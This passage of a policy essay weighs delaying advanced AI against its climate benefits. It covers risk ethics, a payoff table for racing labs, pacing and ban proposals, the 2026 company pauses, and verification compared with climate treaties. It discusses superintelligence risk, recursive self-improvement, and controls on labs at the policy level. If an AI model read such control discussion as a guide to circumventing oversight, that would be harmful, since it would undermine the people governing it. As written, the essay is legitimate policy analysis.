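All these models assume that it is acceptable for someone to go ahead if the average outcome is good enough. Häggström (2025) questions that assumption in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines that you and your family are in a taxi when the driver reaches an opening drawbridge and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing you and your family, so you would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman has asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives a dangerous AI might put at risk.

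The taxi passengers gain only five minutes, while Bostrom's surgical patient gains a long life, which is part of why the two analogies lead to opposite conclusions. If only the climate benefits count, the taxi analogy is closer, although preventing millions of deaths is worth more than saving five minutes. The patient also chooses the operation, whereas one decision about superintelligence covers everybody, and people's interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying in any given year, and could wait a decade for a safer system at very little risk.

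Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent, because so much else threatens humanity. If research cuts AI risk by a tenth each year, the survival formula supports launching at 2 percent risk when other dangers total about 0.2 percent a year, roughly twice the rate Ord's figures imply. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be over 10 percent.

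He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. He would also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. This seems right, because developers have the best access to the evidence and the most to gain from a launch.

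Some people who favour faster AI dispute the moral case for delay. That case usually rests on the claim that extinction would destroy all the value of the future, so even a small reduction in risk outweighs years of lost benefits. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would do that, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and if they were conscious, their lives might matter as much as ours. A utilitarian, who gives equal weight to everyone's well-being, would then need another reason to prefer a human future. Without one, the main question is what people alive today would gain or lose from delay, which is what Bostrom calculated.

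The objection is right that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated assumption about what would come after us. But nobody knows whether the AI systems that replaced us would be conscious or would care about anything worthwhile. If we guessed wrong, we could never correct the mistake, so the uncertainty is a reason to wait and learn more. Many people would also say that they want humanity to survive and don't need a utilitarian argument for it. Nor does the objection help anyone who wants AI for the sake of the climate, since they presumably want people to survive and benefit.

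Consent can't settle the matter as it does in a hospital. Häggström notes that no large project could ever go ahead if every person had a veto, and he considers geoengineering perhaps the closest comparison. Delay also lacks everyone's consent, because a cancer patient who might have lived never agreed to wait. People on low-lying islands didn't agree to the emissions that are flooding them either. Häggström therefore wants a collective decision, made through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he wrote that no such elections were taking place.

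## Could an agreed order be kept?

Even if voters decided that advanced AI should wait until it is safer, companies and governments would have to stick to that decision while each stood to gain by breaking it. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies described this problem in an open letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to help develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet call for one.

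### Why careful companies still race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it.

Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100 units. A careful launch carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, a rushed launch carries 20 percent, and a catastrophe destroys the prize. If both companies wait or both rush, each has an even chance of launching first. If only one rushes, it has a 90 percent chance. The table shows a company's average result.

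| What the company counts | Its choice | Result if the rival waits | Result if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize | Wait | 49 | 10 |
| Only the prize | Rush | 72 | 40 |
| The prize, and a catastrophe as a loss of 200 | Wait | 45 | −27 |
| The prize, and a catastrophe as a loss of 200 | Rush | 36 | 0 |

A company that cares only about the prize should rush even if it knows its rival is waiting, unless rushing carries a guaranteed penalty of more than about 30 units. A company that also fears catastrophe should do what its rival does. With these numbers, it should wait only if it is at least 74 percent sure that its rival will wait too.

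OpenAI's account of its own position sounds much like that of the second company. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

There is little reason to race for climate benefits, because everyone shares them. If a Chinese company designed a much better battery, the lower emissions would help Americans as much as if an American company had designed it. People race for profits and military power, which go mainly to the winner. But shared benefits cause a problem if an agreement makes computing power scarce, because companies will sell it to whoever pays most, and few customers will pay much to help the whole world. A government that restricts AI might therefore have to reserve some computing time for climate research.

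### Could climate work have an exemption?

Holding back advanced AI for everything except climate research would be difficult, because a general-purpose model has its dangerous abilities before anyone decides what to use it for. An exemption for training a "climate" model would therefore be an exemption for training a model that can do everything else, and almost any company could claim it. Even honest energy customers want AI for different purposes, since the same model could help Adnoc find oil and help a solar company improve its panels.

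Governments have more control over who uses a finished model. They could let approved universities run it on monitored computers while keeping it off the market. That would save some of the research benefit, but it wouldn't remove the danger of building the model or testing it inside the company.

### What would the proposals stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress but said this "does not mean halting model training". He wants outside evaluators placed in every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

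Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could also block models that failed independent safety tests. Both of Amodei's essays open with AI's benefits, especially for medicine, but the openings don't include benefits for the climate.

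The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces "Plan A", a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, people keep using AI during the delay in Plan A, and it becomes better aligned and helps with safety research. Climate researchers would presumably benefit from these improvements too. Even if superintelligence would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would add only about 0.2°C of warming, and less capable AI might prevent part of that. Under Plan A, people hand control to AI once they are certain it is fully aligned. Altman has said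 there should be no such handoff.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US lawmakers Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes Casar as saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT."

The definition in their summary may be broader than that assurance suggests. It covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual meaning of advanced AI, and the best existing models might qualify. If Altman is right that AI already outperforms most top scientists, a regulator could have trouble justifying an exemption for ChatGPT. Casar also says the bill would ban models that can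 help design biological weapons. Depending on the wording, that could include tools for designing heat-tolerant crops.

| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | What climate researchers could use | When development could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Each new generation of the most capable models | Today's models, and new ones after testing | After a model passes its tests and any waiting period ends |
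| Plan A | Superintelligence, until 2040 | Less capable AI that improves during the delay | Once people are certain that AI is fully aligned |
| US ban bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development temporarily | Today's chatbots, according to Casar, and new models with federal approval | Once a new agency has rules for advanced AI, but never for superintelligence |

Over the next few years, pacing would hinder climate research the least and the ban bill probably the most. None of the three is aimed at narrow tools such as weather models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the ban was unlikely to pass when its sponsors announced it, because Congress was struggling to agree on even much milder rules.

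### What did the companies pause in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried short pauses. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says this had a "real competitive cost". By November 30 it was describing the September pause in the past tense.

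Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and was not a response to a specific incident. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment projects. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

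Anthropic's customers kept access to its current models. OpenAI said its September pause applied to training and evaluation, and was still offering its most advanced models to new customers in November. Climate researchers could therefore lose time mainly by waiting longer for the next model. If that model would have cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent, which is a very generous assumption, getting it six weeks late would add about 0.0002°C of warming.

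These pauses show that a company can stop some of its most important work for a few weeks and stay in business. They are much weaker evidence that companies would stop for years, especially if their rivals didn't.

### Would a pause hand over the lead?

If careful companies stop and careless ones don't, the first superintelligence will probably come from a careless company. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft.

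Even so, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Thezvi agrees, and thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei believes. But he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined. That question is useful because anyone who still said no would have a main objection other than losing the race.

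China's cooperation may be hard to get while the United States is trying to stay ahead of it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. He also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown. But the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using their talks to prepare ways to verify a future agreement.

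The objection also applies domestically. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leading company could propose rules that suit its own products and timetable. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of Amodei's second essay, but says in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of the sensible things the essay describes.

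This is a good reason to put the rules into law and let someone else enforce them, but it does little to justify rejecting the safety tests themselves, which would apply to Anthropic too.

### Could anyone check?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, to help set these limits. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

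Anthropic has said that a pause would need participation from the leading companies and a credible way to prove that they had stopped, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty on these weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The treaty worked for years but collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

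Inspectors can count chips, much as they count missiles, and measure how much power a data centre uses. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, or whether someone has found a method that needs far fewer of them. Evaluators inside a company could see more of this if the company let them. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi says neither has fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

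Cheating might matter less under a slowdown than under a complete stop, because a small secret project will struggle to overtake declared projects that keep large data centres and go on improving their models. If everyone else has scrapped their chips, the same secret project could become the most powerful in the world.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

A pause in training doesn't stop chip production. If the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year, a company could train its next model after a two-year pause with 16 times as much as before the pause. It might skip the intermediate models that would have shown researchers what was going wrong, and researchers would lose the gradual learning that makes some of them optimistic about alignment.

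At the same rate, six weeks would add only about 17 percent, so this objection applies mainly to long pauses. An agreement could also raise the limit in steps, requiring companies to test a model trained with twice the computing power before training one with four times as much. In the meantime, the spare chips could run existing models, including for climate researchers.

But those limits work only while the agreement lasts. If it collapses after two years, every company will have the extra chips and a strong reason to use them before its rivals do. The summary of Plan A lists the treaty failing as one way the plan could fail. Plan A also includes measures meant to keep AI progress reversible, such as "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". A threat to destroy data centres might discourage cheating, but a false accusation could then start a war.

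### Could "until it is safe" mean never?

Nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a pause that requires proof would be a ban. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has a more practical end point, because it lasts until the new agency is working and has established its rules. But opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund or staff the agency. The delay would harm people waiting for a cheaper way to remove carbon or for a cure, among others.

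In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan also warn that slowing AI could sacrifice large benefits. They suggest taking steps now that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, so that governments could slow AI later if they needed to. This is sensible only if the preparations are finished before the dangerous systems are built.

A fixed review date would prevent a pause from continuing only because nobody had reviewed it. Regulators could publish their evidence every year and decide whether to extend the pause. The agreement would also have to specify what happens if they can't decide. Companies would have a reason to obstruct the review if the pause ended automatically, and people who want a permanent ban would have a reason to do so if it continued automatically. A mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible, so it seems better for the pause on superintelligence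 to continue by default and for pauses on less dangerous systems to end.

Another option is to tie a pause to test results. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer stop certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would pause related work too, and they would all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Because everyone would stop together, the company that reports a problem wouldn't fall behind.

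The tests would have to be good, though. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably predict a model's dangers. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted by Common Dreams. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI says Amodei's waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

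A waiting period would limit acceleration, though Yoon is right that it wouldn't stop it. If AI became able to build its successor in a month, there could be 12 generations a year without a wait. A 90-day wait before each new model could start on the next would reduce that to about three, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow about eight. Even three could be far too many if each were much more capable than the last.

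### What do climate agreements show?

Governments have already spent decades trying to get each other to accept costs for a benefit that everyone shares. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries legally binding emissions targets, but the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, then announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Its emissions were well above its target, but it paid no penalty.

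The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Countries must report their emissions, experts review the reports, and governments submit new pledges every five years, but nobody fines a country that misses its target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The regular reviews have shown how far short the pledges fall but haven't closed the gap.

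Countries have mostly missed their climate targets or left agreements openly, so secret cheating hasn't been the main problem. Better inspections wouldn't have kept Canada in the Kyoto Protocol. Outsiders can already estimate fossil fuel emissions fairly well from records of fuel production, trade and use, although emissions from forests and farmland are much less certain. Verification helps countries that are willing to cut emissions if others do, but countries that would rather leave the cuts to others need a penalty for leaving or a reward for staying.

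An AI agreement could start with far fewer members, since a handful of companies and two countries lead the field. That should make it easier to negotiate than a climate agreement among nearly 200 countries, where a small group can block a decision, as happened at COP31. However, one violation could do much more harm. If a country with 2 percent of the world's emissions ignores a climate agreement, the others can still prevent most of the warming, but a single company that launched an unsafe superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint. That company would also endanger its own staff and country, so it has a stronger reason to keep the agreement than most polluters do, provided it believes the danger is real.
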